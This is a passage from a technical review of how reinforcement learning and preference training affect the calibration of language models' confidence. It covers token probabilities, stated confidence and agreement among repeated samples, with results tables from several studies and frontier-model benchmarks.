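Later models do not all follow this pattern. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, repeated the GPT-4 test on base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from several developers. Most of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, but Mistral's did not. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all their probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread theirs out and were about as well calibrated as their base models, or better. These are finished products whose developers trained them in different and mostly undisclosed ways, so Müller and colleagues treat the role of training as a hypothesis.

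### GRPO and supervised fine-tuning from the same start

Yaldiz and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training each of three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) in two ways on the same 500 examples. One set came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and another from OpenAI Moderation, where the model labels a message safe or unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to output the correct label. With GRPO, the model wrote 32 responses per question, each with reasoning, and received a reward of 1 for a correct final label. In both cases, confidence was the probability of the label's token.

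The table gives accuracy and then ECE on CommonsenseQA, both in percent. The last row is a modified form of GRPO.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 67.5 / 29.9 | 77.0 / 21.0 | 80.5 / 16.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6 / 7.4 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 |
| GRPO | 73.7 / 24.4 | 81.8 / 17.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| GRPO with decision-token loss | 73.7 / 16.0 | 79.2 / 12.9 | 82.4 / 10.6 |

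GRPO raised the 1.7B model's accuracy by 6.2 points and lowered its ECE by 5.5 points, but its confidence stayed close to 1. ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, which is 97.4% before GRPO and 98.1% after. If the model was overconfident in every bin, mean confidence equaled these limits and rose by 0.7 points. Under the same assumption, mean confidence rose by 0.9 points for the 4B model and 1.3 points for the 8B model, while accuracy rose by 4.9 and 3.3 points.

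These models were already extremely overconfident before RLVR, although the abstract by Yaldiz and colleagues describes RLVR as producing extremely overconfident models. On this measure, GRPO reduced the overconfidence only slightly, by correcting some mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, changed the models' confidence. By the same limit, the 1.7B model's mean confidence was at most 75.9% after supervised fine-tuning, a drop of about 20 points.

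The pattern held on datasets the models had not trained on. On XSTest, another set of messages to label safe or unsafe, the 1.7B model's ECE was 11.9 after supervised fine-tuning and 20.2 after GRPO. For both methods, the researchers chose the checkpoint that did best on the test set, so the results are probably a little better than they would be on a fresh test set.

### Why the last letter is almost always certain

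Yaldiz and colleagues first checked whether the starting checkpoints produced any calibrated responses for reinforcement learning to reinforce. They sampled 64 responses per question from each checkpoint. The final token had a probability above 0.99 in 97.6% to 99.9% of responses on CommonsenseQA and 94.6% to 99.8% on OpenAI Moderation. GRPO can only make responses the model has sampled more or less likely, and the final token had a moderate probability in almost none of them.

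The limited variety of responses is a sound reason not to expect better calibration from GRPO, but more varied responses would not have been enough to improve it. GRPO gives a correct answer letter the same reward whatever probability the model assigned it, so it would have pushed even a well-calibrated probability of 0.7 upward.

A second experiment tested where the certainty comes from. For each question, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that had led to a different label, then let the model give a final label. Between 92% and 100% of decisions flipped to the label that the replacement reasoning supported, again with probabilities very close to 1. If the final token reflected a fresh judgment of the question, many decisions should have stayed the same, or at least had lower probabilities.

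The final token therefore seems to copy a conclusion already present in the trace. Its probability of 0.99 is a good prediction of what the model will write next, but ECE compares it with how often that answer is correct. The probability of a copied conclusion measures neither of the two uncertainties that *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes, which are uncertainty about the answer to a question and uncertainty about whether an answer is right given the particular reasoning behind it.

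The borrowed traces in the swap experiment had all reached a clear conclusion. A trace that ends undecided might leave the letter uncertain, so the final token's probability could still carry information about correctness in those cases. Müller and colleagues attribute the spread-out probabilities they saw in Qwen3 to traces that weigh several options. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the near-total certainty that Yaldiz and colleagues measured in the same model family. The two studies used different questions and prompts, and Müller and colleagues forced the model to output a valid option letter, but neither study tests which of these differences matters.

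The comparison between the two training methods is also confounded, because the GRPO models reasoned before answering and the supervised models answered directly. The letter's probability is therefore the overall probability of the answer, $P(a \mid x)$, for the supervised models, but the probability given one reasoning trace $r$, $P(a \mid x, r)$, for the GRPO models. Since the two ECE values are computed from different quantities, some of the gap between them would exist without any difference in training.

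Some of the change in calibration after reinforcement learning could be due to reasoning alone. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer MMLU questions with and without reasoning, with no change to the models. Reasoning made every model more confident on average, and the increase was larger when the answer was wrong. For LLaMA3.1-8B, ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.28. On the full set of questions, ECE fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but their accuracy had also changed. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, ECE rose for all seven models, though for GPT-4o only from 0.07 to 0.09.

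The 17-point increase from changing the prompt is nearly as large as the 22.5-point drop in ECE from supervised fine-tuning of the 1.7B Qwen3 model. The two figures come from different models and questions, so the difference between them is meaningless. But the results of Yaldiz and colleagues cannot establish that supervised training gives better calibration than reinforcement learning when both models reason. That would require supervised training on full reasoning traces, or GRPO on direct answers.

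### Training the last letter separately

If the final token only copies, rewarding whole responses will not calibrate it, so Yaldiz and colleagues trained it with a separate loss. They set its GRPO advantage to zero and added a cross-entropy loss, the kind used in supervised fine-tuning, while GRPO still trained every other token. The target for this loss puts all the probability on the letter the model wrote if the response was correct, and spreads it evenly over all the options if the response was wrong.

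Spreading probability evenly across the answer options when the model's letter is wrong is meant to stop that letter's probability from falling below the others. Pushing it toward zero instead could make the model write a different letter from the one its reasoning supports, and the reward would then no longer match the reasoning.

This choice has a cost that follows from the formula. Take a group of traces that the model cannot tell apart, and suppose that the letter it writes is right in a share $q$ of them. With $K$ options, the average target for that letter, and so the probability with the lowest loss, is

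$$p = q + \frac{1-q}{K}.$$

With two options and $q = 0.7$, the loss is lowest at 0.85, so a model that minimized it perfectly would still be overconfident by 15 points on those traces. Over a whole dataset, the gap would be the error rate divided by $K$. For the 8B model on OpenAI Moderation, where the error rate was 11.5%, that is 5.8 points. The measured ECE was 7.1, compared with 10.7 after ordinary GRPO, so the method may not be able to lower ECE much further on that task.

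ECE fell in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 8.4 points. On CommonsenseQA it remained higher than the supervised models' ECE. On OpenBookQA, a science test the models had not trained on, it fell to 1.9 for the 4B model and 1.8 for the 8B model, lower than with any other method. The differences in accuracy were mostly marginal, as Yaldiz and colleagues say, but the 4B model lost 2.7 of the 4.9 points of accuracy it had gained from GRPO on CommonsenseQA.

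Correcting confidence after training gave lower ECE than the new loss on OpenAI Moderation, the task used to fit the correction. The correction used isotonic regression, which learns a rising step function from confidence to accuracy using questions with known answers. Applied to the ordinary GRPO models, it lowered ECE to between 4.1 and 4.9, compared with 7.1 to 8.7 for the new loss alone. Combining the two gave 2.8 to 3.8. On XSTest, which was not used to fit the correction, neither approach was consistently better. Yaldiz and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether their loss made the final token's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones or mostly lowered it.

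### Confidence at different points in the trace

The final letter is only one of thousands of tokens, and earlier tokens may contain information that it doesn't. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured confidence before, during and after reasoning. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first used supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct reasoning traces, the second used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and the third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own responses and the larger model supplies a target for every token. All three versions reason before they answer, so the comparison avoids the difference in format that complicates the Qwen3 results.

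The paper's score is top-$k$ concentration with $k = 20$. Its results concern ranking, so they cannot show whether any of the models became overconfident, although the paper uses the term "calibration" throughout.

Li and colleagues tested whether the score for a model's first token, taken before the model had written anything, was higher on problems the model could solve. They counted a problem as solved if the majority answer over many samples was correct. Averaged over four benchmarks, AUROC was 0.594 for the starting model, 0.320 after reinforcement learning, 0.526 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.644 after distillation.

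An AUROC of 0.320 is worse than chance. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one has the higher confidence only 32% of the time. Sending this model's low-confidence problems to a stronger model would therefore work worse than sending problems chosen at random. The confidence score still contains information about difficulty, since reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, which is further from chance than the starting model's 0.594. But to use that information, one must know in advance that the ranking should be reversed.

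The averages include benchmarks with few problems. AIME 2024 has only 30, and its AUROC of 0.464 after reinforcement learning is indistinguishable from chance. The MATH500 result is more reliable because the benchmark has 500 problems, of which the trained model failed to solve about 80. Its AUROC fell from 0.613 to 0.255. Li and colleagues suggest that confidence before reasoning gets worse because the reward depends on the outcome and not on individual tokens. At this position the score only measures how predictable the first token of the response is, and rewarding the final answer would not necessarily link that predictability to difficulty. This could explain why the score became less informative, but not why wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones.

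After reasoning, the same model's confidence helped select correct answers. Li and colleagues averaged the confidence score over each complete trace, kept the most confident 10% of traces for each problem, and took a vote among them. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, this raised average accuracy from 57.4% with an ordinary majority vote to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% for the supervised fine-tuned model and from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled model, and barely changed it for the starting model.

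These results are compatible because the first test compares different problems, while the second compares several attempts at the same problem. A model can begin hard problems with a very predictable opening and still be less certain in the traces that reach wrong answers. More than half of the gain comes from AIME 2025, another set of 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%. Accuracy did not rise on AMC 2023, a set of easier contest problems. Selecting the single most confident trace gave 56.9% accuracy, slightly worse than the ordinary vote.

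Li and colleagues plotted average confidence along correct and incorrect traces. After reinforcement learning, the two lines started out almost identical and then separated. After supervised fine-tuning, there was a gap between them through most of the trace. After distillation, the lines crossed, and confidence was higher on the incorrect traces toward the end.

This affects methods that stop weak traces early to save computation. On AIME 2024, the supervised model's accuracy rose steadily from 18.8% to 26.9% as stricter stopping cut the token budget to 30%. The reinforcement-learning model's accuracy peaked at 25.1% with a 50% budget and fell to 22.9% at 30%, probably because a strict threshold stops traces before their confidence becomes informative. Preventing stops in the opening part of the trace raised this model's accuracy at a 40% budget from 22.1% to 26.1%. When choosing among finished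 traces, using only the last 40% of each trace raised average accuracy slightly further, to 63.5% with the top 5% of traces. Li and colleagues chose these intervals using AIME 2024, so the results on that benchmark are not an independent test, but the gains also appeared on other benchmarks.

Confidence that ranks answers better late in a reasoning trace is not necessarily better calibrated. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* found that confidence calculated from token log-probabilities was poorly calibrated at the start of reasoning and that its ECE rose as the reasoning continued.

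Trace length could also account for some of the benefit from filtering. Shorter traces are more often correct, so a score that favors them will look informative for that reason alone. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this with 16 traces for each of 500 problems from a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Among traces for the same problem, DeepConf's lowest-window score had an AUROC of 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on grade-school ones, while ranking the traces from shortest to longest gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score's AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, no better than chance. Average confidence over the trace behaved the same way.

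That model is much smaller than the one Li and colleagues used, and GRPO may have added information that the smaller model lacks. But Li and colleagues do not compare their filter with one that keeps the shortest 10% of traces, so the rise from 57.4% to 62.8% could come partly from favoring short traces.

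## Confidence the model states when asked

Many providers of commercial models do not reveal token probabilities, so a user who wants to know how confident a model is has to ask it, and it replies with a number or a phrase. Reinforcement learning can change this stated confidence by rewarding some statements of confidence over others, or as a side effect of training on something else. RLHF can change it in both ways, but plain RLVR can change it only as a side effect.

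### Ways of asking

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of asking a model for its confidence on the same questions. In the simplest prompt, the model writes a short guess and then a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. In a two-stage version, it writes only the guess, and the researchers ask for the probability in the next turn. Other prompts ask for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers keep the guess with the highest probability. The model can also choose a phrase from a fixed list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance".

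Computing ECE from phrases requires giving each phrase a numerical value. Tian and colleagues took one set of values from a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase suggested to them. For another set, they measured how often the model was right when it used each phrase on questions with known answers. For ChatGPT on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, ECE was 0.166 with the survey values and 0.064 with the measured ones. The measured values are already a form of recalibration, so the 0.064 isn't comparable with the ECE of unadjusted numbers.

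The order of the answer and the confidence number also matters, because a language model bases each token on the text before it. A number written after the answer can depend on that answer, while a number written first is a forecast of whether the coming answer will be right. In the earlier example, where six reasoning traces led to A and four to B, a number stated before the trace could not reflect whether the response would end in A or B. Researchers often ask reasoning models for the number last. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, studies scores that follow both the trace and the final answer.

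### Why the numbers cluster

Qwen3-32B stated 95% confidence on more than half of a set of questions, and other models show a similar pattern. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

One likely cause is the training data. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also suggests that models imitate the language of their training data when they state a confidence score. Imitation would explain why the scores are round numbers, but it would explain why they are high only if confident statements are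 more common than doubtful ones in that data.

The way software picks tokens can hide differences in the probabilities a model gives to different confidence levels. Suppose that, when asked for its confidence on an easy question, a model gives "95" a probability of 0.7 and "70" a probability of 0.3. On a hard question, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The probability-weighted average falls from 87.5 to about 84, but if the software always picks the most probable token, the user sees 95 both times.

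Clustering of stated confidence values creates ties, which pull AUROC toward 0.5. It also hinders training that rewards calibrated statements, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers that the model samples.

Models differ in how much of the confidence scale they use. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 commercial models four-option questions and had them state the probability, from 0 to 100, that each answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers were right more often when it stated higher numbers. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's numbers were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100. The cluster near 25 probably comes from the prompt, which described 25 as the value for a random guess.

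### Stated confidence against sampled probability in 2023

Tian and colleagues tested whether models trained with RLHF could state confidence that was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. The models were ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta. Because they lacked token probabilities for many of these models, they sampled ten answers per question and used the agreement among them to estimate what they call the model's conditional probability.

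The prompt allowed only a short guess with no reasoning, so the share of samples that give an answer estimates the probability of the answer itself. Picking the most common answer biases this estimate upward, as usual. The Claude estimates can also be too high because the researchers sampled those models with a setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 70%. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.75 would then appear in every sample, giving an agreement of 1.0. The number of samples seems to matter less, since using 20 for ChatGPT did not meaningfully improve calibration.

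In the paper's main result, stated confidence was usually better calibrated, often with about half the ECE. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the prompt, as these ECE values for SciQ show.

| Model | Agreement among ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
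| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

With one guess, stated confidence was only slightly better for the two OpenAI models and worse for both Claude models. Asking for four guesses made a much larger difference. On TriviaQA, a single guess was enough to lower ECE from 0.140 to 0.068 for ChatGPT and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4.

Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from the psychological finding that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. A simpler explanation for its effect is that dividing confidence among four guesses leaves less for the top one. This would help an overconfident model but not one that was already calibrated. The TriviaQA results fit that pattern, with GPT-4's ECE rising from 0.024 with one guess to 0.041 with four.

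Asking for confidence in a later turn worsened ChatGPT's calibration when it gave a single guess, raising its expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.340. In this two-stage format, having the model explain its reasoning before it guessed gave an ECE of 0.323.

The results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed. With one guess, stated confidence matched accuracy more closely than agreement among sampled answers did, with a lower ECE on all three datasets. On TriviaQA, however, its Brier score after temperature scaling was worse, at 0.186 compared with 0.156 for agreement. Stated confidence also ranked answers less well there, scoring 0.793 compared with 0.865 on a measure that averages accuracy over the most confident share of answers at every cutoff. Some of that gap could come from accuracy, since the sampling method scores a majority answer and the stated method scores a single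 response.

All of these tests compare two measures of confidence from the same model after RLHF. They show that a model can state fairly well-calibrated confidence on short factual questions after RLHF, but not whether its stated confidence was better or worse calibrated before.

### Reward models that prefer high numbers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared stated confidence before and after preference training. They asked two pairs of published models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer on CommonsenseQA. One pair was a version of Llama 3 8B before and after PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The other was Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Both models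 gave mostly high scores after preference training, but used a wider range before it.

Leng and colleagues tested how stated confidence affects reward models' preferences. They used RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, and added a confidence score to each response. High scores were random integers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random integers from 0 to 3. When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the response was good or bad. When the bad response had the high score and the good response had the low one, the reward models chose the bad response much more often than they had without the scores.

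Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely includes requests for a confidence score. The reward models therefore probably did not learn to prefer high scores by comparing scores in training. They may instead have extended a general preference for confident writing to the scores.

A reward model's preference directly affects the confidence a language model states only if the language model states a confidence score during training. Leng and colleagues also tested this by running PPO twice from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, once on 20,480 ordinary prompts and once on the same prompts with a request for a confidence score added to a quarter of the single-turn ones. Both runs used the original, biased reward model. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA when the models answer directly. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the highest mean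 confidence consistent with both.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.926 |
| PPO, no confidence requests | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.937 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.997 |

Training with confidence requests seems to have pushed nearly all stated confidence levels to the top of the scale. The clearest case is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where the model that answered directly had an accuracy of 0.1046, an ECE of 0.8954 and an AUROC of 0.5. Accuracy and ECE add up to 1, as they would if the model gave every answer full confidence.

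A control run suggests that the reward model is the cause. Leng and colleagues kept the same prompts but retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence scores only on good responses. ECE on CommonsenseQA was then 0.121 instead of 0.222, with almost the same accuracy (0.771).

The evidence that ordinary PPO harms stated calibration is much weaker. For Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and prompt, although the paper describes PPO as raising ECE and lowering AUROC. Higher accuracy explains much of the fall. On GSM8K with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 0.548 to 0.739 and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. For Mistral 7B, the other model in the study, ECE rose on five of six datasets when the model answered directly, though never by more than 0.017.

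### What RLVR leaves unrewarded

In RLHF, a statement of confidence can be part of the response that the reward model scores. Write $s$ for the statement, $r$ for the reasoning trace, $a$ for the answer and $A$ for the advantage of the whole response. The training update then includes the term

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(s \mid x, r, a),$$

where $x$ is the question and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. If two responses differ only in the number they state, and the reward model gives "9" a higher score than "3", the update makes "9" more likely.

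Plain RLVR has no such term. The response ends with the answer, and the update only changes the weights to make the trace and answer more or less likely:

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(r, a \mid x).$$

The model never states its confidence during training, so the reward cannot favor one confidence number over another. But training changes the same weights that produce the number when someone asks for it later, so the number can still change, though the formula doesn't show whether it will rise or fall.

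Adding a request for confidence to RLVR prompts would not give the number a direction either, as long as it comes after the answer and the reward ignores it. For a given trace and answer, the advantage is then the same whatever number the model states, so the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[A\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(s \mid x, r, a)\right] = A\,\nabla_\theta \sum_s P_\theta(s \mid x, r, a) = 0.$$

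The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. With a finite number of samples, the updates will not cancel exactly, and the stated confidence can drift. Confidence stated before the answer is different because it may influence the answer and therefore the reward.

RLVR can also change a model's stated confidence by changing the reasoning trace that comes before it. For example, if RLVR teaches a model to check a result twice in its trace and then settle on it, the model may state a higher number because the preceding text is more assured, even if it would rate any given text exactly as before. To separate this effect from a change in how the model rates text, a researcher could have the checkpoints from before and after RLVR rate the same fixed traces.

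The PPO run whose training prompts included no requests for a numerical confidence comes close to this situation. In that run, the highest possible mean confidence on CommonsenseQA rose by only about 1 point, compared with 7 points when the prompts included requests. But its reward model could still reward confident wording elsewhere in a response, which a correctness check cannot do.

### Where the number comes from

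If a model's stated confidence came directly from the probability it assigns to its answer, training that raised one would tend to raise the other. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether stated confidence is computed this way, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They gave the model a single prompt containing a question, its own earlier answer and a request for its confidence, in that order. They altered the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each token and layer, and recorded how the stated confidence changed.

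The model produces the answer's first token at the colon just before the answer. Altering the activation there affected stated confidence no more than altering one at a control position, but altering the activation at the line break just after the answer had a large effect. That activation cannot depend on the request for confidence, which comes later in the prompt, so the model had evaluated its answer before it reached the request.

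Several kinds of intervention pointed to the same place:

- The researchers computed the difference between activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding it at the line break raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered stated confidence. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, where the model states its confidence, the peak came later, in layers 30 to 35.
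- They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which dropped stated confidence to the lowest category. Restoring only the original activation at the line break brought part of it back.
- They moved the line-break activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

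The swap is especially informative because it rules out the possibility that the line break only stores the content of the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the answer's average log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

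The model evaluates its answer after writing it, so training could change the answer's probability without changing the confidence the model states, or the reverse. For example, RLVR could raise the probability of an answer from 0.6 to 0.9 while the model still evaluates that answer as it did before and states the same confidence. A reward for stating high confidence could change how the model converts its evaluation into a number without changing which answer it gives.

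The experiments establish only this possibility, because Kumaran and colleagues altered activations in finished models and did not compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Training changes weights that the model uses at every position, so answer probabilities and stated numbers could still change together.

The tests also covered only three open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the main experiments used short answers without reasoning. The one reasoning model, Magistral Small, gave similar results when the researchers restored or swapped activations at the line break. But removing the information there had little visible effect, apparently because the trace contained other copies of it. A long trace may have no single place where the model forms its confidence.

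*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models represent accuracy and stated confidence separately. A linear readout of the activations gave a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, but its direction was almost at right angles to the direction for stated confidence (cosine similarity below 0.04). Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually this close to a right angle, so the result suggests that the two signals are unrelated rather than opposed. Adjusting activations so that stated confidence matched the internal estimate substantially lowered calibration error. Some of the error in stated confidence therefore seems to come from how the model reports confidence, not from a lack of information about whether it is right.

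### Frontier models in 2026

The most widely cited figures for stated confidence come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which ranks models on 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Each model gives an answer and a confidence. The leaderboard reports calibration error as the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin. This error is never smaller than ECE for the same bins, so adding it to accuracy again gives an approximate upper limit on mean confidence.

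The table shows some of the models listed for *Humanity's Last Exam* on May 1, 2026, with all values in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
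| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |

When the benchmark came out in January 2025, models typically had calibration errors above 80 and accuracy below 10%. By late 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard scored 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39. Higher accuracy alone could account for much of the drop in error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is 28 points lower than GLM 4.5's, but its accuracy is 38 points higher, so Gemini may state higher confidence on average.

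Comparing models of equal accuracy avoids this problem. Another model on the late-2026 leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but a calibration error of only 20, so its mean stated confidence can be at most about 67%. A capable model can evidently answer very hard questions without stating extreme confidence.

The benchmark's design exaggerates overconfidence. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if several leading models of the time had answered it wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80% of 1,000 candidate questions and always states 80% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the organizers keep only the 200 questions it got wrong, its accuracy on them is zero and it looks overconfident by 80 percentage points. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which were not used to select the questions, though they may make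 some of the same mistakes as the older ones.

Errors in the answer key have the same effect, since a model gets no credit for a correct answer that the key marks wrong. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* could be wrong. The organizers partly replicated the finding and have since published a version of the benchmark that they revise regularly.

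*ConfidenceBench* reports less bleak results. Its 200 private questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, and Claude was underconfident in all four categories. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

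Two respondents can have nearly the same Brier score even if one is much better at judging which of its answers are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and scored 0.103. If it had stated 82.7% for every answer, it would have scored $0.827 \times 0.173 = 0.143$, so its stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 but was right only 70.5% of the time. Stating 70.5% for every answer would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence was much better than the model's at separating right answers from wrong ones.

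These figures all describe finished products, so they cannot show what reinforcement learning changed. They also depend on settings such as reasoning effort. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the same underlying GPT-5 model at three levels of reasoning effort and found Brier scores of 0.141 at low, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to test the checkpoint from just before that training on the same questions, with the same prompt and a comparable amount of reasoning.

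## Confidence as agreement among repeated samples

Sampling agreement is the share of repeated responses that give the most common answer. It can be measured without token probabilities or asking the model for a confidence score, but it requires generating many responses per question. It depends directly on the distribution of final answers, which reinforcement learning with a correctness reward changes.

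### Merging rules and temperature

Measured agreement can depend heavily on which answers are counted as the same. Suppose four responses out of ten are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and three are "Lyon". Exact string matching gives an agreement of 0.4, while grouping answers by meaning gives 0.7. If training then teaches the model to write "Paris" in all seven cases, agreement under exact matching rises to 0.7, although the model is no more likely to name Paris than before.

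Nakkiran and colleagues use two stages to avoid this. A language model first reduces each full-sentence response to a short standard form, so that "Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle". For non-mathematical questions, the same model then judges whether two short forms mean the same thing. These judgments can be inconsistent: the model may match X with Y and Y with Z but not X with Z. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) add each response in order to the first group whose first member matches it. Agreement among these three responses would then be 1.0 if Y came first, because X and Z both match Y, but 0.67 if X came first, because Z doesn't match X.

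Temperature also affects agreement, and more so when the model reasons, because it affects every token of the trace. Suppose a correct solution requires three correct choices, each with a probability of 0.8, and every wrong choice leads to a different wrong answer. At temperature 1, the correct answer has a probability of about 0.51. At temperature 0.5, each correct choice has a probability of 0.94 and the correct answer 0.83. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so agreement is 1.0 however uncertain the model is. Comparing two checkpoints therefore requires the same sampling settings for both.

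### Base and instruction-tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. They tested base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or (for mathematics only) after written reasoning. Every prompt included five examples in the desired style. The researchers measured calibration with SmoothECE, the variant of ECE without bins.

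Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. It made little difference whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy across base models, so the weaker models gave less consistent answers roughly in proportion to how often they were wrong.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The paper's abstract attributes this to reinforcement learning, but these models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, and their developers used different methods after that. Comparing base and instruction-tuned models can't separate the effects of these training stages.

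To examine the training stages separately, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with only supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. Since the DPO version had gone through the same kind of supervised training, DPO is the likely cause. But DPO does not sample new answers during training and reward them, as PPO and GRPO do, so the comparison shows the effect of one form of preference optimization on one model, not the effect of RLVR.

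*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) adds GRPO to a similar comparison, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO made calibration worse. The study does not derive confidence from repeated samples, so it supports a general contrast between the training methods but provides no evidence about agreement.

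### How next-token training can calibrate agreement

Agreement is calibrated in base models, which is surprising because pretraining rewards good next-token predictions without reference to the share of responses that mean "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by considering how a miscalibrated model could lower its loss.

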